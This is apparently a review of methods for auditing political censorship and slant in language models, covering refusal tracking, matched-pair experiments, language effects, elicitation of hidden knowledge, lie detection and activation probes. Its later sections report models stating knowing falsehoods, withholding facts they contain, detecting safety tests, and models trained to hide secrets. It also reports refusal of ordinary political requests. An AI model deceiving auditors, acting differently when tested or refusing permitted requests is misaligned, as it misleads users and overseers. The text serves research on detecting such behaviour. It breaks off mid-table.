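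Asking for repetition is practical because the correct output is known exactly, but it limits what the system can find. A model that repeats a page about Tiananmen might still give the party line when someone asks what happened there.

In the summer of 2025, AI Watchman recorded two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Each topic has at most ten pages, and the system tries each page once per round, so the increase reflects at most four pages. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, a difference of two pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30 percent soon afterwards.

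Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending GPT-4.1 some of the pages 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Open refusals, of 100 |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 also avoided repeating the "Abortion" page in the other 12 runs, but without openly refusing. The regular rounds had never recorded a refusal for "Anti-abortion movements", so one try per page can miss a page that the model usually refuses. The reruns clearly show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages. They are weaker evidence that the refusals had only just started, because nobody had run the pages 100 times before the spike. Even if the model's behavior had not changed, each earlier round would have had a 12 percent chance of recording no open refusal for "Abortion".

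The Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion pills that same week. Dai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but say they can only speculate. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, add that GPT-5's rate was back to normal a week later. An annual audit would almost certainly have missed the episode. They recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. Dai and colleagues put the cost of weekly single runs on DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models at $11,180 to $14,300 a year, so sending each prompt 20 times would cost well over $200,000 a year.

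The count of refusals can also fall because a model words its refusals differently. AI Watchman finds most refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost completely new list. An auditor who kept the old list would have reported a large drop in refusals that was partly an error. With the new list, the rate still fell from 3.9 to 1.2 percent. But GPT-5 often offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed, and the system doesn't count such replies unless they also contain a refusal phrase, so some of GPT-5's apparent openness was evasion.

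DeepSeek's responses about Taiwan are a small example of the switch that Frank describes. In February 2025 it refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April it answered the same request with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". One page is weak evidence of how DeepSeek is changing overall, but the April answer would have registered as an improvement in AI Watchman's refusal count.

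Much cheaper tests can detect that a model has changed, but not how. When a model writes, it computes a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next, and some interfaces report the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and compared the average probabilities for the first token of the reply over time. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They tracked 189 hosted models for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 models hosted by Fireworks and 11 among 71 hosted by Chutes.

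Only about a quarter of the models they could reach through OpenRouter reported these probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for short prompts where the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the model can then switch the output from one token to the other. Neither test can distinguish new political training from new hardware, but an auditor could run one every hour and repeat the expensive political questions only when it detects a change.

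### Why auditors should store everything

Researchers can't find out what a hosted model would have said last month unless someone asked it then. This is Metaxa and Engler's main argument for continuous records. The 2024 US election is better documented than most events because the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November, and its dataset is public.

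A score may be useless for comparing releases if the auditor didn't record exactly which model produced it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes how the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The company had announced this, but software that used the old name kept working, so an auditor could easily have mistaken the difference for a change of policy. Release dates also need checking, since Frank dates Qwen3.5-9B to February 2026 and Yang and colleagues date it to November 2025. For a downloaded model, an auditor should keep the weights or a digital fingerprint of them, and for a hosted one, they should record the full model name, the host and the time of each request.

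The settings matter just as much, including the system prompt, language, randomness, and whether reasoning or web search was on. If one auditor tests Qwen3.5 with reasoning and another tests Qwen3 without it, they can't attribute a difference in steering to the new release.

Auditors should also keep the full answers and any error messages, because labels go out of date. Frank's refusal count alone would not let anyone recheck whether Qwen3.5-9B's two short scripts were refusals. With the answers, a later researcher can apply a new phrase list, or have people read the replies that an AI judge scored 5.00. An auditor who has kept an open-weight model can also ask it new questions years later, but will have only the stored answers for a hosted model that the company has since replaced.

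## Experiments that change one element of a question

A model that often refuses questions about Chinese politics may be avoiding that subject in particular or anything that looks risky. Auditors can separate these explanations with a matched pair, two questions that are alike except for one element, such as the country named. A generally cautious model should refuse both about equally often. If a model refuses one version much more often, the cause is the changed element or something the model associates with it.

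### Requests that differ only in the place named

The most thorough experiment of this kind appears in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), for which Menglin Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. One asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. A second version moves the strike to Lyon and Marseille and names the French government instead. A third uses two invented towns, Riverton and Oakvale, and refers only to "the government". The three versions are otherwise identical.

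Each of 18 policy topics appears with these three kinds of place. The requests also vary in whether they ask for help organising other people or only with writing something alone, and in whether they support or oppose the government. The researchers sent every request once, in English, to ten models. Two AI judges labelled the answers, with a kappa of 0.93 for refusal.

| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place |
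|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China. Kimi, for example, supplied a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Human coders found a similar gap in a sample of 480 answers, with refusal rates of 77.3 percent for China and 21.6 percent for foreign places. The coding rules count an answer as a refusal if it only redirects the user or answers a safer question, so these rates include some answers defined above as evasions.

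Liu and colleagues used invented towns to check whether the models react to place names in general. They compared the rates for foreign and invented places with an equivalence test, because an ordinary significance test may find no difference simply for lack of data. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the rates differ by at least 10 points and checks whether the data rule that out. The estimated difference was 4.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which rules out a difference of 10 points or more (p = 0.004). The paper also calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable, which goes too far, since 4.5 points is more than two standard errors from zero. But a difference that small can't explain a gap of 62 points.

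It is less clear that the models react to China alone. The American models also refused more for China, and organising a strike there is more dangerous for the user than organising one in France. A model could refuse because of that danger without any bias towards the Chinese government. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models consistently refused more requests for political material when the request named a country with tighter limits on speech. All the real foreign places in the Liu experiment were in democracies. A fourth version set in Vietnam or Iran would show how much of the gap is specific to China and how much applies to repressive countries in general. Danger to the user probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it was almost three times as large in the Chinese models as in the American ones.

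### A matched-pair calculation

Averages hide large differences between the four Chinese models. ByteDance's Doubao refused 98.6 percent of the 72 requests about China and 61.1 percent of the 72 foreign versions, which is 71 and 44 requests. These totals almost fix how the pairs must have come out:

| | Foreign version refused | Foreign version answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China version refused | 44 | 27 | 71 |
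| China version answered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The only other arrangement that fits is 43, 28, 1 and 0. The effect of the place depends on the pairs in which the model refused one version and answered the other:

gap = (refused only for China − refused only for the foreign place) / pairs

gap = (27 − 0) / 72 = 37.5 points

If the place made no difference, each of the 27 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to go either way. If the pairs were also independent, the chance that all 27 would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^27, or about one in 67 million. This figure overstates the evidence, because the four pairs on each topic share most of their wording. If pairs on the same topic always behaved alike, there would be only about seven independent cases, and the chance would be about one in 64.

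Doubao refused both versions of 44 pairs. Most of its refusals about China therefore look like general caution about political requests, since it also refused the same requests about France. DeepSeek refused almost as many requests about China, 65 of 72, but only 8 of the foreign versions, so at least 57 of its 65 refusals disappeared when the place changed. A survey that asked only about China would have made the two models look alike.

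This calculation doesn't measure steering. If a model answers both versions, the pair counts as showing no effect, even if the answer about China is full of praise for the government. Qwen3.8 Max answered 21 of the 72 requests about China, and the refusal count doesn't show what those answers contained.

The same subtraction works on steering scores. Qwen3.5-9B refused none of Frank's 16 Chinese-language questions, but its steering score averaged 5 on them and about 1 on the matched questions about Western countries. That gap of about four points would not show up in a refusal count. This comparison is less clean than the one for Doubao because more than the country changed: the Western questions appear to have been in English and included milder wordings.

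American models can also differ greatly in slant while refusing at similar rates. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 refused 10 percent of a set of political requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8 percent, but Gemini scored 91 percent for even-handedness and Grok scored 53 percent.

### Organising people and criticising the government

Liu and colleagues also examined which political activities the Chinese models refuse. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often leave criticism of the government online but remove posts that could lead to collective action. If the models follow the same pattern, they should resist organising even when it supports the government. The rates below combine all three kinds of place.

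| | Refused: user writes alone | Refused: user organises others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. A model that only protected the government from criticism would have little reason to refuse a pro-government rally. But the models also refused about 42 percent of requests that asked only for criticism, so they are less selective than the censors in the earlier research. Most of the models could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests.

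This result is less secure than the one about place, because the two versions of a request differ in more than a name. One asks for help recruiting residents for a strike, while the other asks for an evidence-based "strike brief" to publish in newspapers. The task, the number of people involved and the risk all change together. To test whether organising raises refusals in general, the researchers added 12 harmless requests, such as planning a charity book drive. Organising raised refusals of these by only 8 percentage points, a net difference of two answers out of 24. The effect was 19 points larger for political requests, but the p-value for that difference is 0.037 if topics are treated as the independent units and 0.26 if the four models are.

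Asking a model to organise people raised Doubao's refusals by 49 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 2, so the average does not hold for every Chinese model. It also raised American models' refusals by about 15 points.

### Why the comparison by country of origin was inconclusive

The same researchers also compared Chinese models with American ones, which is a more familiar design. They used 58 harmful political requests, such as asking for help to rig an election or stage a coup, and 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity. If the Chinese models were especially sensitive to politics, the gap between the two groups of models should be larger for the political requests.

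| | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models refused | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| American models refused | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Difference | 24.1 points | 5.7 points |

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 18.4 points. To see whether that could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues calculated the same figure for all 70 ways of splitting the eight models into two groups of four. About 17 of the 70 splits gave a result at least as large, so p = 0.243.

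The estimate also depends on two models. Gemini refused only 20.7 percent of the political requests and GPT-4o 60.3 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude refused nearly as many as the Chinese models did on average. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the estimate falls from 18.4 points to −0.9. Most developers would also want a model to refuse to help with a coup, so a high refusal rate on these requests is weak evidence of censorship.

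Chinese and American models differ in training data, size and general caution, and any of these could produce a gap between the groups. The experiment with place names avoids this problem by comparing each model only with itself, on requests where just the place changes, such as from Guangzhou to Lyon. All four Chinese models responded differently depending on the place, with gaps of 38 to 79 points. The experiment can't show whether regulation, training text or a company's own policy caused these gaps, because the researchers changed the requests and not how the models were built.

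### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, organising people had almost the same effect as before, about 29 points. The gap between China and foreign places fell from 62 points to about 18.

This is partly because the models deflected much more often in Chinese. If hedged or redirecting answers are counted as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rises to 32 points, which reverses only about a third of the fall. A gap can also shrink because a model becomes less willing to help with foreign places, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that people writing in Chinese get more help with Chinese politics.

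The paper describes "deflection" as avoiding direct help, but its coding rules define it as providing part of what the user asked for. The label probably covers some evasions, and it may cover useful answers with many warnings. The Chinese labels were also preliminary, because nobody had yet resolved the AI judges' disagreements.

### Telling safety refusals from political ones

Yadav and colleagues varied how pointed a prompt was by comparing the politically charged prompts in PSP with versions that named only the topic, in the form "Can you answer questions about...?" A model might refuse the original because it looks harmful, but the topic alone is harmless, so they count a refusal of the topic-only version as censorship.

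| Model | Refused the original | Refused the bare topic |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |

The study names Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 as models that actively censor, but the evidence for Llama 3.1 is very weak. The judge marked 87 percent of Llama 3.1's answers to the bare topics as failures, and the refusal rate excludes these. Open refusals made up only 3.5 percent of all its answers.

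DeepSeek made this version of R1 by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's answers. It refuses fewer of the pointed prompts than the original Llama does, but about 12 times as many of the bare topics. A general increase in caution should have raised both rates, so DeepSeek's training probably made the model more likely to refuse certain subjects. The pooled rate doesn't show which ones.

However, the method is an unreliable way to recognise censorship. By its measure, GPT-4o censors more than Qwen. A model that answers "Yes" has only agreed to take questions and may refuse the next one, while a model that answers "No" may be honestly admitting that it knows little about the topic. The two versions also differ in length and task, not only in political intent. Putting non-political topics into the same template would show how often each model answers "No" when the topic isn't political.

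### A ladder of wording

Frank keeps the subject fixed and makes the wording harsher across four levels: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. The neutral level uses plain factual questions such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while the provocative level includes statements such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Each of the eight Chinese subjects is matched with a Western one, which makes 32 questions about China and 32 about other countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 neutrally, which helps confirm that the questions themselves were answerable.

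A model that refuses even the plain question probably has a rule about the topic. Frank reports this pattern in Chinese models, which refused Tiananmen questions however they were worded. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, by Frank's account, refused only the harshest versions, and a model that does this is more likely reacting to the tone.

The reasoning is sound, but the evidence about Phi-4-mini is incomplete. The model refused none of the English questions, the only set with all four steps. Its few refusals came in Chinese, where Frank asked only the accusatory and provocative versions, so they could reflect the language, the tone or both.

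Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), provides better evidence for a topic rule. It used 120 prompts in 15 political categories, and an automated count found refusals to all eight Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112. The count missed some refusals, so the true total may be higher. The overall refusal rate of 7.5 percent would hide this pattern and look like mild caution.

Pan and Xu note that calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" rather than an artist might change a model's response. They used the same wording for every model and did not test this, so their refusal rates may partly reflect the labels in their questions.

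### Language and the presumed reader

An auditor can also ask the same question in different languages. Pan and Xu did this and found more refusals in Chinese. The Chinese models refused Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions much less often than the full set, but those questions concern different subjects, so they are a comparison group, not matched pairs.

The language of a question affects slant as well as refusal. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models. Fortune reports a similar comparison by Waight and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet's answer in Chinese was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent.

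Ozerov suspected that models infer from the language who is asking and what that person expects. To test this, Vals AI added an instruction saying the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. That supports the idea, but the training text in each language could also affect the answers. Vals also found slightly more favourable answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, than in the traditional characters used in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

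Refusals complicate these comparisons, because a pair with one refusal has no second answer to compare. *Model Audit*, an online update to the research by Waight and colleagues, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the audit's prompts in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent. The original method usually rated a refusal below the full answer in the other language, so a refusal could be mistaken for a difference in favourability. The update drops every pair that contains a refusal, which gives a cleaner measure of slant, but only for questions that the model would answer in both languages.

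*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) involved the same choice, in an experiment that changed only the political identity the user claimed. Its main analysis treats a refusal as a missing answer. An alternative scores it as 5, the midpoint of the political scale, on the reasoning that users take a both-sides reply as a centrist position. Like a score of 0 on Ozerov's scale, this can make a slanted model look more moderate than it is.

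### Forcing a yes or a no

Some auditors make models answer only yes or no because such answers are easy to count. The Vals AI survey showed that this restriction can change the results and make models more aware of being tested.

Forced-choice questions remove some of the behaviour an audit needs to measure, because a model that would have declined, changed the subject or given a long, one-sided account has to pick a side instead. Its "no" to a question about human rights abuses might replace a refusal, an evasion or a steered answer, and the auditor can't tell which. The format can also exaggerate small effects. Ozerov first noticed the difference between simplified and traditional characters in multiple-choice questions, where it was much stronger than in free answers.

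Test awareness is a separate problem because it varies between models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores on one measure of it ranging from 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to nearly 80 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The scores come from safety scenarios, not political questions, but they suggest that a question format that makes a test more obvious could change some models' answers much more than others'. An auditor who needs yes-or-no answers can ask a yes-or-no version and a long-answer version of each question, vary their order, and check whether the two answers agree.

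## Tests of whether a model knows more than it says

Matched questions can show what makes a model refuse, but not whether the model contains the answer. If a model says nothing useful about Tiananmen, the facts may be missing from its weights, which would suggest a gap in the training text. If the weights do contain the facts, the cause is more likely to be post-training or instructions.

### Ignorance, withholding and falsehood

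A model is ignorant of a fact if its weights don't contain it. If they do, the model withholds the fact when it refuses or evades the question, and states a knowing falsehood when it contradicts the fact. A model that claims to have no information about a fact its weights contain withholds the fact and also makes a false statement about itself.

These tests need a practical definition of knowing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model reliably says it once the researcher removes a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training. The second criterion is hard to apply to censorship, because the pressure is in the weights and can affect every version of the question. Auditors therefore look for a run, language or task where the pressure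 is weaker.

Models also fail to recall facts that nobody wants to hide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage of the article, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) took questions that three small models had each answered correctly in all six attempts and changed the surrounding prompt. The models then got 4 to 24 percent of them wrong. Some errors appeared even when the new prompt added only a request to be factual and one worked example.

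Models normally fail to state some of the facts they contain, so to show withholding, an auditor has to compare sensitive facts with harmless ones that are equally obscure. Suppose a model demonstrably contains facts of both kinds but fails to give 60 percent of the sensitive ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Ordinary recall failure could then explain about half of the missing sensitive facts.

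| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | No run, language or task produces the fact more often than guessing would |
| Ordinary recall failure | The fact appears in some settings, and similar harmless facts go missing about as often |
| Withholding | The fact appears in some settings, but the model refuses or avoids it far more often than similar harmless facts |
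| Knowing falsehood | The fact appears in some settings, but in others the model contradicts it, far more often than it does with similar harmless facts |

Of the possible reasons a model doesn't give an answer, ignorance is the hardest to establish, because even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to score how likely each answer was to be correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

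*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds look largely alike inside a model and differ clearly only in the final layers. A refusal's internal traces may therefore also fail to show whether the model knows the answer.

### The same fact in another run, language or task

The simplest evidence that a model knows a fact is that it states the fact in another answer. Repeating the question may be enough, as when Qwen denied in one answer out of five that China had dismissed its foreign minister. With a commercial service, the auditor also has to make sure that the fact didn't come from a web search.

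Changing the language can give a clearer result. When Frank asked GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 32 politically sensitive questions in English, it answered all of them accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Ignorance can't explain the refusals, because the model had supplied the history in English. Worse recall in Chinese would more naturally produce mistakes or vague answers than refusals confined to these subjects.

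The size of the effect is less certain, because Frank reports three refusals out of 16 Chinese questions in one place and four in another. The Chinese set also had no plainly worded questions, so it doesn't show how GLM-Z1 would have handled them.

An auditor can also change the task. The Chinese models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* often refused requests that only criticised a government. To find out whether the models had mistaken criticism for organising, Menglin Liu and colleagues asked them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused this task, and they labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time. Doubao refused to classify 62 of 432 items, and all 62 were about political organising in China.

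The three models could therefore recognise a distinction that they often failed to apply when refusing requests. This is evidence about their abilities rather than their stored facts, because the request contained everything needed for the classification.

### Censored models as a natural test

To test whether a method uncovers hidden knowledge, researchers need a model known to hide some, and they have usually made one by training a model to lie. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue that such models may be poor substitutes, because the trained behaviour can be narrow, easy to detect for irrelevant reasons, or unlike whatever makes ordinary models say false things. Chinese developers had already released models that gave false answers on political subjects but occasionally gave correct ones.

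A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models built for research on lying and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Casademunt and colleagues built their test in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward.
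2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions freely, responded to each test question 20 times. The researchers split its responses into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. This left more than 1,500 facts.
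4. Gemini then checked which of those facts each tested answer mentioned or contradicted.

The selection in step 2 favoured false answers, because the scoring gave falsehoods 0, refusals 50 and correct answers 100. The test is therefore better suited to studying falsehood than refusal, and its rates don't show how often Qwen misleads ordinary users. One American model supplied the reference facts and another checked them, so on disputed questions a high score may only mean agreement with those two models.

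The researchers compared honesty elicitation with lie detection. Honesty elicitation tries to get a truthful answer by instructing the model to be honest, changing the form or context of the question, training the model further on honest answers about unrelated subjects, or altering its internal activations. Lie detection tries to classify the model's answer as true or false without changing it.

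Nearly all the elicitation methods helped. The table shows results for one of the strongest, which placed truthful answers to unrelated questions before the test question. The table pools ten answers per question and counts a fact as given if the model stated it correctly more often than contradicted it.

| Model | Facts given: ordinary | Facts given: with examples | Facts contradicted: ordinary | Facts contradicted: with examples |
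|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 49.7% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 20.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave more than three times as many facts with the examples as without them. The examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, and DeepSeek had generated their answers itself, so the extra facts almost certainly came from its own weights. Longer answers could explain some of the increase, but they would normally contain more contradictions too, and contradictions fell sharply.

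The share of facts that one method recovers is a poor measure of how much information a model contains. Qwen3-VL-8B produced about half of the facts with the examples, but 73.2 percent after further training on honest answers. That training data was also unrelated to the censored subjects.

No method removed every falsehood, and the gains don't necessarily mean that a method made a model more honest. Examples unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did training Qwen on an ordinary set of chat answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. That wouldn't weaken the evidence that the model knew the facts. But all 90 questions concern censored topics, so the results don't show how much the same methods would improve recall of harmless facts.

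### Whether a model can recognise its own false answers

To detect lies, Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers the model flagged and the share of truthful answers it accepted, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Who judged the answer | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
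|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told another had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |

Qwen3-32B performed almost as well as the uncensored judge, which suggests that it could often tell that its own answers were false. But it might have recognised official slogans without knowing the facts. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty conflicted, so the task was easier than judging every answer.

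The confession result for Qwen3-VL-8B is a warning about taking admissions at face value. Asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, the model admitted fault for 20.5 percent of the untruthful answers and 51.6 percent of the truthful ones:

balanced accuracy = (20.5 + (100 − 51.6)) / 2 ≈ 34%

An auditor who believed these confessions would have done worse than one who tossed a coin.

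Hollinsworth and colleagues later used the same 90 questions with detectors that read a model's internal activations. On five of six models, the detectors ranked a false answer above a truthful one at least 98 percent of the time. This test also used only clear cases, because an AI judge had first kept only the answers it rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true.

### Models trained to keep a secret

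When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know exactly what it is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

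The best methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but nearly all of them failed with the secret word. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, while an auditor of a commercial model seldom knows what is missing. For gender it had only two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

Methods that uncovered planted secrets did not reliably work on censored models. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was among the best ways to uncover the secrets, but it lowered the honesty scores of both Qwen models in the later study. Filling the context with examples did little to expose the secrets, but it was among the best methods on the censored models. The examples differed in content, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they do support testing methods on naturally censored models as well.

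Cooney and colleagues tried to make planted lies more realistic by training 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. Detectors that did not read the reasoning scored 0.50 to 0.65 in balanced accuracy on these models, where 0.50 is chance, compared with a typical 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers simply told a model to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' newer detectors did much better on most models of this kind. They failed on one that was supposed to be hiding that it deliberately did poorly in mathematics, but further checks suggested that the model might not have believed this when questioned.

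### Guesses and suggestions

The main danger in elicitation is that the model invents what the auditor seems to want. The sentence about special training that the China Media Project inserted had this weakness. A hint that the official account is false can also produce a vague admission of repression from a model with no information about the event. Such a hint is much less likely to produce a correct name, date or symbol, so auditors should look for specific details that the question doesn't contain.

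Asking a model the same question several times helps rule out lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. They also chose facts that were hard to guess and turned reasoning off when testing whether a fact was stored, because a model can work out an answer it never learned. But a model can make the same plausible guess every time, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it appears. Agreement across languages and differently worded questions is harder to explain as a repeated guess.

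Questions with no true answer test the method. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about a value missing from a supplied document, to see whether the model makes one up. A political auditor could similarly ask about an invented protest or activist. If the method produces as many confident details about invented events as about real ones, its results on the real events are not evidence of hidden knowledge.

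Control questions can also cover subjects on which the model has nothing to hide. Cooney and colleagues also asked the models trained to conceal the user's gender about the user's age and hair colour. A detector that flags the models' honest denials on those subjects is reacting to the form of the question or to denial in general.

Auditors can use a comparison model to check whether information comes from the model under test or from their own method. Cywiński and colleagues took the same internal readings from the original models, before the secrets were added. These readings were essentially no help to the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. For a recent political event, a model whose training ended before the event would be a good comparison. If it produces the same "hidden" facts under the same method, they must have come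 from the question or from guesswork.

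## Probes and interventions inside the model

With an open-weight model, an auditor can also examine the numbers that the model computes before it writes an answer. The auditor can use a probe to test whether those numbers indicate that the model recognises a sensitive subject, or an intervention to change them and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers have fairly good evidence that models recognise politically sensitive questions, including models that answer them accurately. It is less clear how that recognition leads to a refusal, and very little research has looked at how it leads to a steered answer.

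### How a linear probe works

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer uses that list as its input. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each layer represents a token as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A linear probe looks for a flat boundary in that space with one kind of prompt on each side. It multiplies each number in the list, *h*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

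score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

A positive score means "sensitive" and a negative one means "not sensitive". Training adjusts the probe's weights until the scores fit the researcher's labels.

Frank probed nine small models with 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 similar questions that had nothing to do with the Chinese Communist Party. The probe read the activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. It sorted all 48 questions into the correct group in every model, at every layer tested.

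### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

If three dots on a sheet of paper are not all in a row, a straight line can separate the red ones from the blue ones however they are coloured. With four dots this can fail, for example when two opposite corners of a square are red and the other two are blue. Each extra dimension allows one more dot, so a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can generally separate 4,097 dots under any labelling.

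The algebra gives the same result. To score sensitive questions +1 and the others −1, the probe's 4,096 weights must satisfy 48 equations, one for each question. Unless one question's activations are an exact linear combination of the others', a solution exists for each of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible labellings.

In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that probes distinguishing food from technology, science from history, and geography from music all scored 100 percent. Probes trained on the political questions with labels shuffled 200 times also scored 100 percent at every layer from the third on. A perfect score on politics is therefore no evidence that the model represents politics in a special way.

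### Testing the probe on a new subject

A better test is to train the probe on five of the six political subjects and see whether it can sort questions on the sixth. Frank's probes did this with 94 to 100 percent accuracy at the best layer of each of eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

The differences between the eight models are tiny. Qwen3-8B's 97.9 percent reflects one mistake, on a question about Xinjiang. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results, so the paper reports an average over a fixed band of middle layers as a check. Using this average made little difference for six models, but the other two did much worse.

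| Model | Best layer | Average of middle layers |
|---|---|---|
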